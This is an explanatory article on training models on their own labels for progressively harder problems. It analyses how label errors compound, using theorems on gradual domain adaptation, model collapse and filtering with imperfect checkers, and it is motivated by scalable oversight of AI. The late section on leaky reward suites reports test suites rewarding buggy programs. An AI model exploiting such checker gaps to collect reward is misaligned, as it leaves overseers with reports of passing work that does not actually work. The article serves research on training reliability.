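# How errors grow when a model labels progressively harder problems for its own training

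## How a model comes to train on its own labels

A machine learning model usually learns from problems paired with correct answers, or labels, that people or a trusted program supply. In self-labelling, the model answers new problems itself, and its answers, right or wrong, become training examples for its next version. The easy-to-hard form of this method starts with seed data, a set of easy problems with reliable labels. A model trained on the seed data labels slightly harder problems, trains on those labels, then repeats the process with problems slightly harder still. Nobody corrects the labels the model produces, so an early mistake can recur in every later round.

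Training a model on its own labels is an older idea than language models. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest ways of learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) defines as model outputs used as training labels. Language researchers called the approach bootstrapping, and a classic example is Yarowsky (1995), *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. In one task, Yarowsky had to determine whether the word "plant" meant a living thing or a factory in 7,538 passages. He used two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", to label about 2% of them. He trained a classifier on those, let it label the rest, kept the labels above a probability threshold, retrained, and repeated until the unlabelled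 remainder stopped shrinking. In these older methods, the unlabelled examples come from the same population as the labelled ones. Labelling progressively harder problems is more demanding, because the new problems in each round lie outside the range covered by trusted labels.

### The oversight motive

Researchers are interested in training models on their own labels partly because expert labels are slow and expensive, and partly because people can label easy problems reliably but not the hardest ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even PhD students and PhD holders can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions.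 Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

Human judgement is systematically flawed on some hard problems, and a model trained on those judgements learns to reproduce the flaw. Random errors would matter less. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-bearing aether without supporting evidence. The paper describes two ways around the problem. Developers can train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise, or they can break a hard task into parts that people can judge. Self-labelling borrows from both, since it generalises in many short steps and often splits problems to obtain its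 labels.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar case on its Alignment Science Blog for training only on easy tasks with trustworthy labels, especially where oversight of the hard tasks would be systematically wrong. This differs from "weak-to-strong" generalisation, in which people label the hard tasks, but unreliably. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) makes the same distinction, since human labels for hard tasks may not exist at all in its setting.

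Training a model on its own labels still leaves errors in the training data. It replaces human errors on the hardest problems with the model's errors on problems slightly harder than those it can already solve, which helps only if the model's errors are fewer or easier to catch.

### The loop and its notation

The loop needs a difficulty level, a number that orders problems from easy to hard. For sums it can be the number of digits, and for mazes the number of steps in the path. Ordinary questions have no natural scale, so Hase and colleagues list stand-ins such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Difficulty also depends on what the model has already seen. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) treats multiplying a six-digit number by a one-digit number as harder than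 multiplying two five-digit numbers if the training data stop at five digits.

The notation follows theirs, with small changes. Each problem $x$ has a correct answer $y^*(x)$. The seed data $D_0$ contain correctly labelled problems up to level $d_0$, and training on them gives the model $M_0$. Each round $r = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ then runs as follows.

1. Raise the level from $d_{r-1}$ to $d_r$ and draw new, unlabelled problems at the new level.
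2. Have the current model $M_{r-1}$ produce a label $\hat{y}$ for each problem, either directly or with extra work.
3. Apply a filter $G$, which keeps a pair $(x, \hat{y})$ when $G = 1$ and discards it when $G = 0$. The pairs it keeps form $D_r$. A loop without a filter keeps everything.
4. Train on the old and new data together, $D_0 \cup D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_r$, to get $M_r$.

The label error rate of the round is the share of wrong labels among those that survive the filter:

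$$\rho_r = \Pr[\hat{y} \neq y^*(x) \mid G = 1].$$

Because $\rho_r$ counts only labels that survive the filter, a filter can lower it while discarding many correct labels. Nobody running the loop can observe $\rho_r$ directly except on test problems with known answers, because measuring it requires correct labels, and the method is used because those labels are missing.

Old data stay in the training mix partly to keep the model from losing abilities it already has. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, half of each round's training examples come from the newest self-generated data, and the rest come evenly from all earlier sets. The model therefore keeps training on the correct seed data, but also on the mistakes from every earlier round.

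The method depends on the assumption that $M_{r-1}$ is right often enough on questions just above its own level, so the schedule raises the difficulty gradually. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) formalises the schedule as a sequence of question distributions, one for each round and each harder than the last. The natural comparison is a loop that draws from an even mixture of all levels in every round, so the model gets the hardest questions from the start.

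### One sum through two rounds

Suppose the seed data are sums of numbers with up to two digits, the level rises by one digit each round, and both the extra work and the filter are left out. In a two-digit sum such as 78 + 56 = 134, the carry out of the tens column becomes the first digit of the answer, so the seed data contain no case where that carry must be added to further digits. Suppose, then, that when two neighbouring columns both overflow, $M_0$ drops the second carry if there are digits in the next column.

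In round 1 the model labels 478 + 356, whose correct answer is 834. The units give 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3 but drops the carry. The hundreds then give 4 + 3 = 7. The label is 734, and the pair goes into $D_1$ with nothing to distinguish it from the correct pairs. Double overflows of this kind occur in about a quarter of random three-digit sums, so $\rho_1$ is about 25%. $D_1$ also holds no counterexample, because the model has mislabelled every sum of this kind.

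In round 2 the next model, $M_1$, labels 2478 + 5356. It was trained on 734 as the answer to 478 + 356, and it gives 7734 instead of 7834. If it has learned the fault as a general rule, it also makes errors in the new thousands column. For example, it labels 1682 + 2354 as 3036 instead of 4036, because the tens and hundreds both overflow and it drops the carry from the hundreds. About 38% of random four-digit sums now get a wrong label, though the model has picked up no new fault. With ten-digit sums, the same fault would make more than four in five labels wrong.

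Part of that growth comes from length alone, since a longer sum has more places where two overflows can meet. Training on the labels also adds errors, because cases that were missing from the seed data now appear in thousands of training examples with wrong answers. Any new mistakes in later rounds add to these.

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, called this danger "error avalanching", in which label errors grow over rounds until performance collapses. An error rate that rises slowly and then levels off is not an avalanche, and the model may still be usable. Older work also describes the problem, including the survey by Amini and colleagues, which mentions the "snowball effects" of cascading pseudo-label mistakes.

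### Labels that beat the model's direct answers

Amini and colleagues note that if a classifier labels all the unlabelled data at once and a new classifier is then trained on the result, the new one performs the same as the old one. To improve, the model needs labels that are better than its unaided answers. A filter can provide them by discarding bad labels, and an improvement step can do so by doing extra work at labelling time.

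$M^+_{r-1}(x)$ is the answer that $M_{r-1}$ reaches with the extra work. As long as $M^+_{r-1}$ errs less often than $M_{r-1}$ on the same problems, its answers are worth training on. After training, $M_r$ should directly give the answers that $M_{r-1}$ needed the extra work to reach. If the same extra work then improves on $M_r$'s direct answers, the loop can continue. Zhang and Parkes call the extra work a "policy improvement operator", a term from reinforcement learning for a procedure that turns any strategy into a better one.

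Search is the classic improvement step. A chess program that picks a move without looking ahead may lose its queen. If it instead tries each candidate move and follows the likely replies a few turns deep, it finds the loss in advance, and the best move it finds becomes the label. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, trained on the results of such a search.

Written reasoning serves the same purpose for language models. Zhang and Parkes have the model add the last digits and then rewrite the rest as a smaller sum. For 478 + 356, the last digits add to 14, so the answer ends in 4 and the model still has to add 47 + 35 + 1, a two-digit problem with a carried 1. Their seed data include such problems, so the model can get 83 and therefore 834. The reasoning has reduced the original problem to one that the trusted labels cover. The next model then trains on the question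 and answer without the reasoning.

Voting doesn't require a new way to solve the problem. For example, five models trained from different random starting points might each compute 478 + 356. If four answer 834 and one answers 734, the majority label is 834. Voting works to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Splitting a problem replaces one hard question with several easier ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, split 1133 + 2244 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, then join the results into 3377. (Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, also builds answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones.) Joining the results can introduce errors even when each part is right. The same method splits 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins them into 33105 instead of the correct 3405,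 because it doesn't carry the 1 from 105 over to the 33. Shin and colleagues can filter out such cases by checking for blocks whose sums have too many digits.

These devices work well together. In the "simplify-then-guess" method of Zhang and Parkes, the model shortens a sum up to five times, guesses the full answer after each shortening, and takes the majority of the guesses. An error in the fourth shortening doesn't affect the first three guesses, whereas in a single chain of reasoning it would make the final answer wrong.

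### Four sources of checking

What a filter can remove depends on the source of its verdicts. Without checking, every label enters the training data, including the label 734, and $\rho_r$ equals the error rate of the procedure that made the labels.

The easiest check is whether the model agrees with itself. Besides counting votes, Zhang and Parkes ask for both $a + b$ and $b + a$ and discard the problem if the answers differ. This catches errors that depend on chance or on the order of the numbers. It doesn't catch the wrong answer 734, because 356 + 478 overflows in the same two columns and the faulty model gives 734 again. An error that a model repeats each time is called a self-consistent error, and agreement makes it look trustworthy.

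A learned checker is a model that judges whether an answer is correct. It can add knowledge that the labelling model lacks, but it also makes mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) states formally that the training signal in such a loop depends only on the checker's verdicts, not on whether the answers are actually correct. Repeated rounds therefore remove the errors the checker can detect and keep the rest. A checker trained on easy problems must also stay reliable on harder ones, a risk the loop already takes with the labelling model.

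An exact verifier accepts an answer only if it is correct. Lee and colleagues describe one for mazes without loops, where a path is the shortest if every move follows a real connection, the last node is the goal, and no node repeats. These tests take much less work than finding the path. Without the test on moves, the verifier would not be exact, because it would accept a route that jumps through a wall to the goal. The rules of a game and the checkers for formal mathematical proofs are also exact verifiers. For addition, the exact verifier is a calculator, which could have supplied the labels itself, so addition is of little use except as a test bed. The research judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no exact verifier.

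Exact checking brings $\rho_r$ to zero, but it cannot supply correct labels that the model never produced. If $M_0$ gets every double overflow wrong, checking with a calculator removes all of those sums, and $D_1$ contains no examples of what the model needs to learn. This is a gap in coverage, the range of problems for which at least one correct label appears. Closing it requires a better improvement step or new seed data rather than more filtering.

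## Bounds on how label error grows from round to round

Whether mistakes pile up depends on how much of the old error a round passes on and how much new error it adds. Let $e_r$ be the share of problems at the level of round $r$ that the model $M_r$ gets wrong. The simplest description of the loop is then

$$e_{r+1} = a\,e_r + b.$$

The factor $a$ multiplies the error from the previous round, and $b$ is the error that would appear even if the previous model made no mistakes. Applying the rule $r$ times gives $e_r = a^r e_0 + b\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{r-1})$.

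If $a$ is above 1, the error grows exponentially. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a seed model's error of 0.1% grows past 10% in seven rounds. Better seed data help little here, since cutting the seed model's error to a tenth delays this by only three or four rounds. If $a$ is exactly 1, the new errors add up, so $b = 1\%$ adds one percentage point a round. If $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$ whatever the seed model's error was. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1\%$, it settles at 2%.

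The error avalanche that Zhang and Parkes describe for arithmetic is an example of the exponential case. Most theorems about $a$ and $b$ come from research on data that drift over time, such as photographs taken across several decades. They apply to self-labelling only to the extent that harder problems resemble drifted data.

### Why the error can double

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied the loop and called it gradual self-training. Their classifier sorts examples into two classes, and each round brings slightly shifted examples instead of harder ones. In one experiment, a network sorted portraits of American high-school seniors by gender. After training on portraits from 1905 to 1935, it was right on 98% of other portraits from those years but only 75% of those from 1969 to 1973. Self-labelling the later portraits directly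 raised the 75% to 77%, and working through the years in between raised it to 84%.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight boundary. It assumes that in every round some linear classifier gets nearly all examples right with a margin $\gamma$, a strip on either side of the boundary that stays almost empty. Between rounds no example moves further than a distance $s$, which must be smaller than $\gamma$, and the proportions of the two classes stay fixed. The theorem measures error by a loss that counts 1 for a wrong answer and a fraction for a right answer inside the margin. One round then gives

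$$\text{new loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1 - s/\gamma}\,\times\,\text{old loss} \;+\; \alpha^* \;+\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the loss of the best linear classifier for the new round, $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples, and $C$ is a constant. The factor $a$ is at least 2, and it rises the further examples move in each round. If they move by half the margin, $a$ is 4, and an error of 0.1% can grow to more than 25% in four rounds. Over $T$ rounds the bound grows like $e^{cT}$ for some constant $c$.

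The proof shows where the factor comes from. An example that lies further than $s$ from the boundary stays on the correct side when it moves, so only examples near the boundary can get wrong labels. Their share is at most the old loss divided by $1 - s/\gamma$. These wrong labels count twice in the bound. Even the best classifier for the new round disagrees with them, so the new model may fit less well, and it is fitted to the labels rather than to the correct answers.

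Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the error grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The examples lie on a line, with the classifier's boundary at 0 and all negative examples at −10. Nearly all positive examples are at about 1, but a small share are at −0.1, where the classifier mislabels them. Over two rounds, a few more positives move from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.1. The classifier labels them positive at 0.5 and negative at −0.1, and because it trains on its own labels, the boundary doesn't move. Each group that crosses the boundary is twice as large as the one before. The error starts at 0.1% and passes 10% after sixteen rounds. A boundary at −5 would have classified every example correctly in every round.

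Under these assumptions, the error stays at zero for any number of rounds if the classes are perfectly separable, the seed model has zero loss, and unlabelled data are unlimited, because $e_0$ and $b$ are then both zero. If the data do not shift, the loss grows at most linearly, reaching no more than $T + 1$ times the original loss after $T$ rounds.

Real runs do far better than the worst case. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues rotated 2,000 images of handwritten digits by three more degrees each round, and the network still classified 93% of them correctly after twenty rounds. If the error had doubled each round, an initial error of 0.1% would have reached 100% by the tenth. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the network isn't a linear classifier, but the more likely reason for the gap is that rotation, unlike the constructed case, doesn't push ever larger groups of examples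 across the boundary.

### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, brought $a$ down to 1 by changing the assumptions. They require that a small change in the input changes the classifier's output only a little, and likewise for the loss. Inputs must lie in a bounded region, and the class of models must not be too flexible. They also measure drift by a kind of average distance that examples move, where Kumar and colleagues use the largest distance. With $\Delta$ for the average drift per round, each round adds at most a constant times $\Delta + 1/\sqrt{n}$, and after $T$ rounds

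$$e_T \;\le\; e_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $O$ hides constants and $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithms. The term $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path from the first data set to the last. The term $T/\sqrt{n}$ is the cost of learning from a limited sample in every round. The last term shrinks as $T$ grows, because the loop has seen $nT$ examples in all.

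This is consistent with the constructed case, in which no example moves more than 0.6 in a round, but the share of examples that move keeps doubling, and so does the average distance. Under the newer bound, this is faster drift.

If the first and last data sets are fixed, the formula also implies a best number of rounds. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, explain it as a trade-off: more rounds mean more accumulated labelling mistakes, but also more data. Their estimate of the best number is the larger of two quantities,

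$$\frac{L}{\Delta_{\max}} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1}{1 + \Delta_{\max}\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the distance from the first data set to the last and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest average step allowed. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the expression on the right is never above 1. In practice, then, the advice is to take as few rounds as the largest tolerable step permits, and to go by the shortest path. Wang and colleagues did find a best number in experiments on four data sets, where the final error first fell and then rose as they added rounds.

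The additive bound limits the harm from self-labelling, but it is no better than the guarantee for a seed model that is never retrained. The bound rests on a lemma that any classifier's error differs between two data sets by at most a constant times the distance between them. This lemma also applies to the seed model without retraining, so that model's error on the last data set is at most $e_0$ plus a constant times $L$, and $L$ is never more than $T\Delta$.

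A new model that merely copies the old one would satisfy the bound, and Amini and colleagues warn of this danger. Kumar and colleagues found that they had to force the model to change by using regularisation, which keeps it from fitting its labels too easily, and by converting its graded confidence into definite labels. With both, gradual self-training reached 84% accuracy on rotated digits, compared with 46% without regularisation and 44% with graded labels. The gains are also much larger than the additive theory can explain, so training must be correcting some of the labels. In their main comparison, accuracy on the most rotated digits rose from 32% for the untouched seed model to 88%, and *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reaches 97% with a more elaborate method.

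### When training corrects its own labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which $a$ falls below 1. The main condition is called expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes can turn one into the other, as with two slightly different crops of one photograph. A class satisfies expansion with factor $c$ if every small set of its examples has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large as the set.

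Consider the set of mislabelled dogs in a collection of pictures. By expansion, it has at least $c - 1$ times as many correctly labelled dogs among its neighbours. The training objective penalises the model both for departing from its labels and for giving neighbouring inputs different answers. Keeping the wrong labels would mean either answering neighbours differently or giving up the more numerous correct labels next to them. Overriding the wrong labels costs less. The resulting bound is

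$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\times\,\text{label error} \;+\; \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples that lie so close to another class that small changes can alter the correct answer. The factor $a = 2/(c-1)$ is below 1 when $c$ is above 3. For one toy distribution in the paper $c$ is 6, so $a$ is 0.4. A label error of 10% then becomes at most 4% plus a small term, and if the same conditions held in every round, the error would settle at no more than $4\mu$.

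The theorem also requires that fewer than a third of the examples in each class start with wrong labels, and $c$ is at most 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. If that rate is 20%, $a$ is at least 0.5, and at 30% it is at least 0.86. The theorem therefore guarantees less correction as the labels get worse, and none once the rate reaches one third.

Other results in this regime also rely on the structure of the data. Kumar and colleagues show that if each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud and the clouds move slowly enough, a roughly right seed model recovers the best possible boundary, given unlimited unlabelled data, because the gap between the clouds shows where the boundary belongs even without labels. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) trains each classifier to withstand the worst shift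 that stays within a set distance and keeps the data in a known family. Its bound applies one function $T$ times, and the slope of that function corresponds to $a$. In the main corollary the slope is at most 2/3, so the error never exceeds $3b$, which is $b/(1-a)$ with $a = 2/3$. Without the restriction to a known family, the error can again grow exponentially.

Correction can also remove what the model had right. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) derives the exact error for linear regression with more input features than examples, where each model labels fresh inputs for the next. Random noise from the original labels fades with each round, but so does the true signal. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples and the signal lies along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others. Each round then halves the inherited noise and keeps 96% of the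 signal. After ten rounds, the noise is down by a factor of about a thousand, but only 65% of the signal is left. Error therefore falls at first and later rises, so it is best to stop in between. Weaker signals disappear sooner, which matters if harder problems depend on rare cases.

### What keeping the seed data changes

All the models so far train only on the newest labels, but Lee and colleagues' loop keeps the seed data and every later set. Research on model collapse, the gradual decline of models that train on the output of earlier models, shows what difference keeping the older data makes.

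Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies in linear regression. Each model's predictions, with fresh random noise added, become labels for the next. Let $E$ be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. If new data replace the old, the error of the $r$-th model is $rE$. If the data accumulate, it is

$$E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{r^2}\right) \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E \;\approx\; 1.64\,E.$$

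The hundredth model has 100 times the original error under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. Accumulation dilutes each new batch. The $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$. Having more data accounts for only part of the benefit. If each model trains on a set as large as the accumulated one but drawn entirely from its predecessor, the error grows logarithmically without limit, reaching about five times $E$ at the hundredth model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bounded result beyond linear regression.

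Experiments mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Test loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. A model that generates faces still got worse when data accumulated, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

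The seed data don't have to remain a large part of the mix for this to work. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data stays high enough. But *Position* (2025) notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since accumulation keeps the error bounded even as the real share falls towards zero. This is encouraging for Lee and colleagues' mix, which is only about 5% seed data by round ten.

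However, accumulation protects against random errors because they point in different directions and average out, which errors from a wrong rule, such as the dropped carry in 478 + 356 = 734, don't do. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyses a mixture of real data and data labelled by an incorrect rule, again in a linear model. As the amount of data grows, the error levels off at a floor that scales with the square of the bad data's share. Halving that share cuts the floor to about a quarter, but eliminating the floor requires removing nearly all of the bad data.

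### From drifting data to harder problems

In the drift theorems, $b$ comes from imperfect classifiers, small samples and the drift itself, so more data and smaller steps reduce it. Rising difficulty adds another source. The model that drops carries labels every two-digit sum correctly, so $e_0$ is zero, but it mislabels about 25% of three-digit sums, so $b$ is about 25%. More unlabelled three-digit sums don't help, because no seed example contains the step that the model lacks. The safe case of Kumar and colleagues doesn't apply either. The seed model is perfect and a perfect rule exists, but the safe case also requires every new example to lie close to an old one that the model gets right by a clear margin, and nothing in the seed data is close to a double carry with more digits to follow.

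Harder problems are easier to handle than drifting data in one respect, which is that the correct labelling rule can stay the same. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) has to assume that the correct labelling changes only slightly between steps, and He and colleagues assume that some set of features has the same relation to the label in every round. Addition meets both assumptions because its rules never change. But a constant rule doesn't by itself stop errors from growing. In the constructed example, a boundary at −5 was correct throughout, and the error still grew exponentially.

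The theorems need each new problem to be close to one the model already solves, and a gradual increase in difficulty may not ensure this. Kumar and colleagues tested this by mixing a growing share of strongly rotated digits into the upright ones, instead of rotating all the digits a little at a time. The mixture changed slowly, but each strongly rotated image was still far from anything the model could classify. Accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for going straight to the final data. A curriculum that mixes in more and more very hard problems would have the same weakness. How close a new problem is to a solved one also depends on how the model represents it. Going from three-digit to four-digit numbers is a small step for a model that repeats the same column procedure once more, but a large one for a model that has memorised three-digit patterns.

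Expansion is harder still to carry over, because it was designed for a few large classes with many similar members. In arithmetic each possible answer is its own class, and longer sums have answers that never occurred before. Some sums do have neighbours in the same class. Moving 2 from one number to the other turns 478 + 356 into 480 + 354, which has the same answer but only one overflowing column, so the faulty model gets it right. Training the model to answer both sums alike might then correct the error, but for other answers it would spread the error. About 90% of the ways to write 800 as a sum of two three-digit numbers involve a double overflow, and the faulty model answers 700 to all of them. Because these wrong labels heavily outnumber the correct ones, training for consistency would push the model towards 700.

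Similarly, the correct two-digit sums in the seed data reduce the share of training examples with the dropped carry, but they give no evidence that dropping it in longer sums is wrong.

The remaining option is to improve the labels themselves. If a filter or an improvement step removes a share $f$ of the wrong labels and changes nothing else, the inherited error falls from $a\,e_r$ to $a(1-f)\,e_r$. With $a = 2$, removing more than half of the wrong labels brings the factor $a(1-f)$ below 1. Labels joined from several parts need a separate bound, since one wrong part can make the whole label wrong. An improvement step can also lower $b$, as Zhang and Parkes's shortened sums do by supplying the missing carry. A filter that catches only random slips doesn't remove the dropped carries, so it doesn't lower the $b$ they cause.

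## What theory says about filters, imperfect checkers and stalling

How much good a filter does depends on how many correct labels it has to choose from. Suppose that a share $p$ of the candidate labels at some difficulty level are correct, and that the filter accepts correct labels at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. Of all the candidates, it then keeps a share $pt$ that are correct and a share $(1-p)f$ that are wrong. The purity of the kept labels, meaning the share of them that are correct, is

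$$\text{purity} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} = 1 - \rho_r.$$

The table gives the result for a checker that accepts 90% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones.

| Correct candidates ($p$) | Share kept | Purity | Share kept if $f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 98.6% | 72% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 94.7% | 45% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 9% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 0.9% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but on harder problems it faces far more wrong labels, and the 5% it accepts eventually outnumber the correct labels. The filter multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong labels by $t/f$, which is 18 here. If 10% of the candidates are correct, holding the label error rate to 5% takes a factor of 171, so $f$ would have to fall to about 0.5%. A loop that moves to harder problems therefore needs a checker that improves too. But in *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect the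 tests that check computer programs to become less reliable as the programming problems get harder.

An exact verifier has $f = 0$, so its labels are correct at every level, but they become scarce as the problems get harder. At $p = 1\%$, only 9 candidates in 1,000 survive. The same kind of shortage hampers the search for formal proofs.

### How many wrong labels training can absorb

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out when filtered labels are clean enough to train on. They studied a two-class linear classifier trained only on machine-made labels. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate of the unfiltered labels is below $1/(1 + f/t)$, and gets everything wrong if the error rate is above that. This is equivalent to requiring a purity above one half, so a purity of 67% would give perfect accuracy and a purity of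 15% would make every answer wrong. For the checker in the table, purity falls to one half when $p$ drops to about 5%.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result is this sharp because the analysis treats label errors as independent random noise. If errors are random, correct labels that outnumber wrong ones overall also outnumber them on each kind of problem. But dropped carries all occur on sums with a double overflow, so correct labels on other sums don't offset them. The purity condition would have to hold for each kind of problem separately.

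Feng and colleagues also tested filters on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. It was within 1% of the right answer on 20% of matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered predictions, 50 times the original training data, did worse than the original. With an exact filter, accuracy nearly doubled. With filters that kept all good predictions and a random share of the bad ones, the new model overtook the original once the filter rejected a little under half of the bad predictions. By the purity formula, only about a third of the kept labels were then within 1%, which is less than the theorem requires. This was probably enough because a prediction that is 2% off still helps the model learn, whereas a wrong label in a two-class problem trains the model toward the opposite answer.

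A stronger model isn't always a better checker. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a Llama-2 model write news summaries, then trained it further on a selection of them. The model improved when it selected the summaries itself, but having a Llama-3 model select them was about as useful as picking at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

### Filtering the same problems again

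A purity of 15% is low, but still much better than 1%. If the model learns to answer as the kept labels do, 15% of its next candidates for the same problems are correct. A second pass through the same filter raises the correct share to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%.

Rad and colleagues prove a general version of this for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. In their analysis, the outcome depends only on the sign of $t - f$. Wrong answers die out if $t$ is larger, though more slowly with a noisy checker, and take over if $f$ is larger. The one exception is a question the model never answers correctly, because training then has no correct answer to favour. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model that writes Python programs, they deliberately corrupted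 the test results, and accuracy rose when $t$ was larger and fell when $f$ was larger. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports a high tolerance for artificial noise. The model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker made 5% errors of each kind, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts are random.

The repeated gains require the checker's mistakes to be random. If it always misses the same kind of wrong answer, as a test suite does when it never tries a program on an empty list, the second pass removes nothing that the first let through, and purity stays at 15%. Real test suites seem to fall between these two cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not amplify the natural errors of such suites. The share of wrongly accepted programs shrank in one of three cases and stayed flat in the other two. Close to half of the reward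 for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

Yi and colleagues show that, in a linear model, a loop with a biased checker always converges to the checker's own estimate if the number of accepted labels keeps growing. A stricter checker makes the loop converge sooner, but to the same estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but the checker estimates 11 and accepts any label within 2 of that. A model that estimates 7 produces labels scattered around 7. Only the highest pass, so the next model's estimate is higher. The estimate keeps rising past 10 until it reaches 11, so the error falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 1. A model that started at 9.5 would end up less accurate than it began.

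The same pattern appeared when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then trained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic 10% of its own output, as judged by a second network. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, quality levelled off early or got worse, and with no judge it got much worse.

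Testing each new model before accepting it might catch the point where improvement turns into decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if there is no limit on what the models may compute, every test that is sure to finish will either accept some change that is not an improvement or miss one that is. A perfect test does exist when the score is bounded and the list of candidates is finite, but it detects improvement only on that score. This is a serious restriction for self-labelling, because the trusted scores cover the easy levels and the decline may begin on the hard ones.

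### When every kept label is correct

Even with an exact verifier, a loop can stall for lack of data. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses such a loop with $n$ questions per round. If $n$ were infinite, one round would make any model perfect, which never happens in practice, so the analysis concentrates on limited data. A model with accuracy $x$ keeps about $xn$ answers, and more answers make for more reliable training. With high probability, the accuracy after the round is at least

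$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{A}{\sqrt{x - B}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $\gamma$ is the share of questions on which the model succeeds much less often than its average.

Suppose a model with accuracy $x$ is guaranteed an accuracy of $F(x) = 0.95 - 0.2/\sqrt{x - 0.01}$ after one round. From a starting accuracy of 0.10, the guarantee rises to 0.28, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.71 over four rounds, because each better model yields more filtered data for training the next. It cannot rise past about 0.711. From a start of 0.05, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee exceeds the starting accuracy only for starts between about 0.061 and 0.711, and a larger $n$ widens this interval at both ends. A model that starts at 0.80 is guaranteed only 0.73, since noise in the new training data could lower its accuracy more than the filter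 raises it.

These numbers are a floor. Actual performance can be quite different, and a model without a guarantee may still improve. The constants in the example are also optimistic. $A$ grows with the number of models that training could produce. With 10,000 questions a round, if all but a share $\gamma$ of them have at least half the average success rate, $A = 0.2$ allows at most about $2^{72}$ possible models. 72 on-off switches could encode that many, while language models have billions of adjustable numbers. The paper's answer is that fine-tuning a pretrained model explores only a small part of the space of possible models, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

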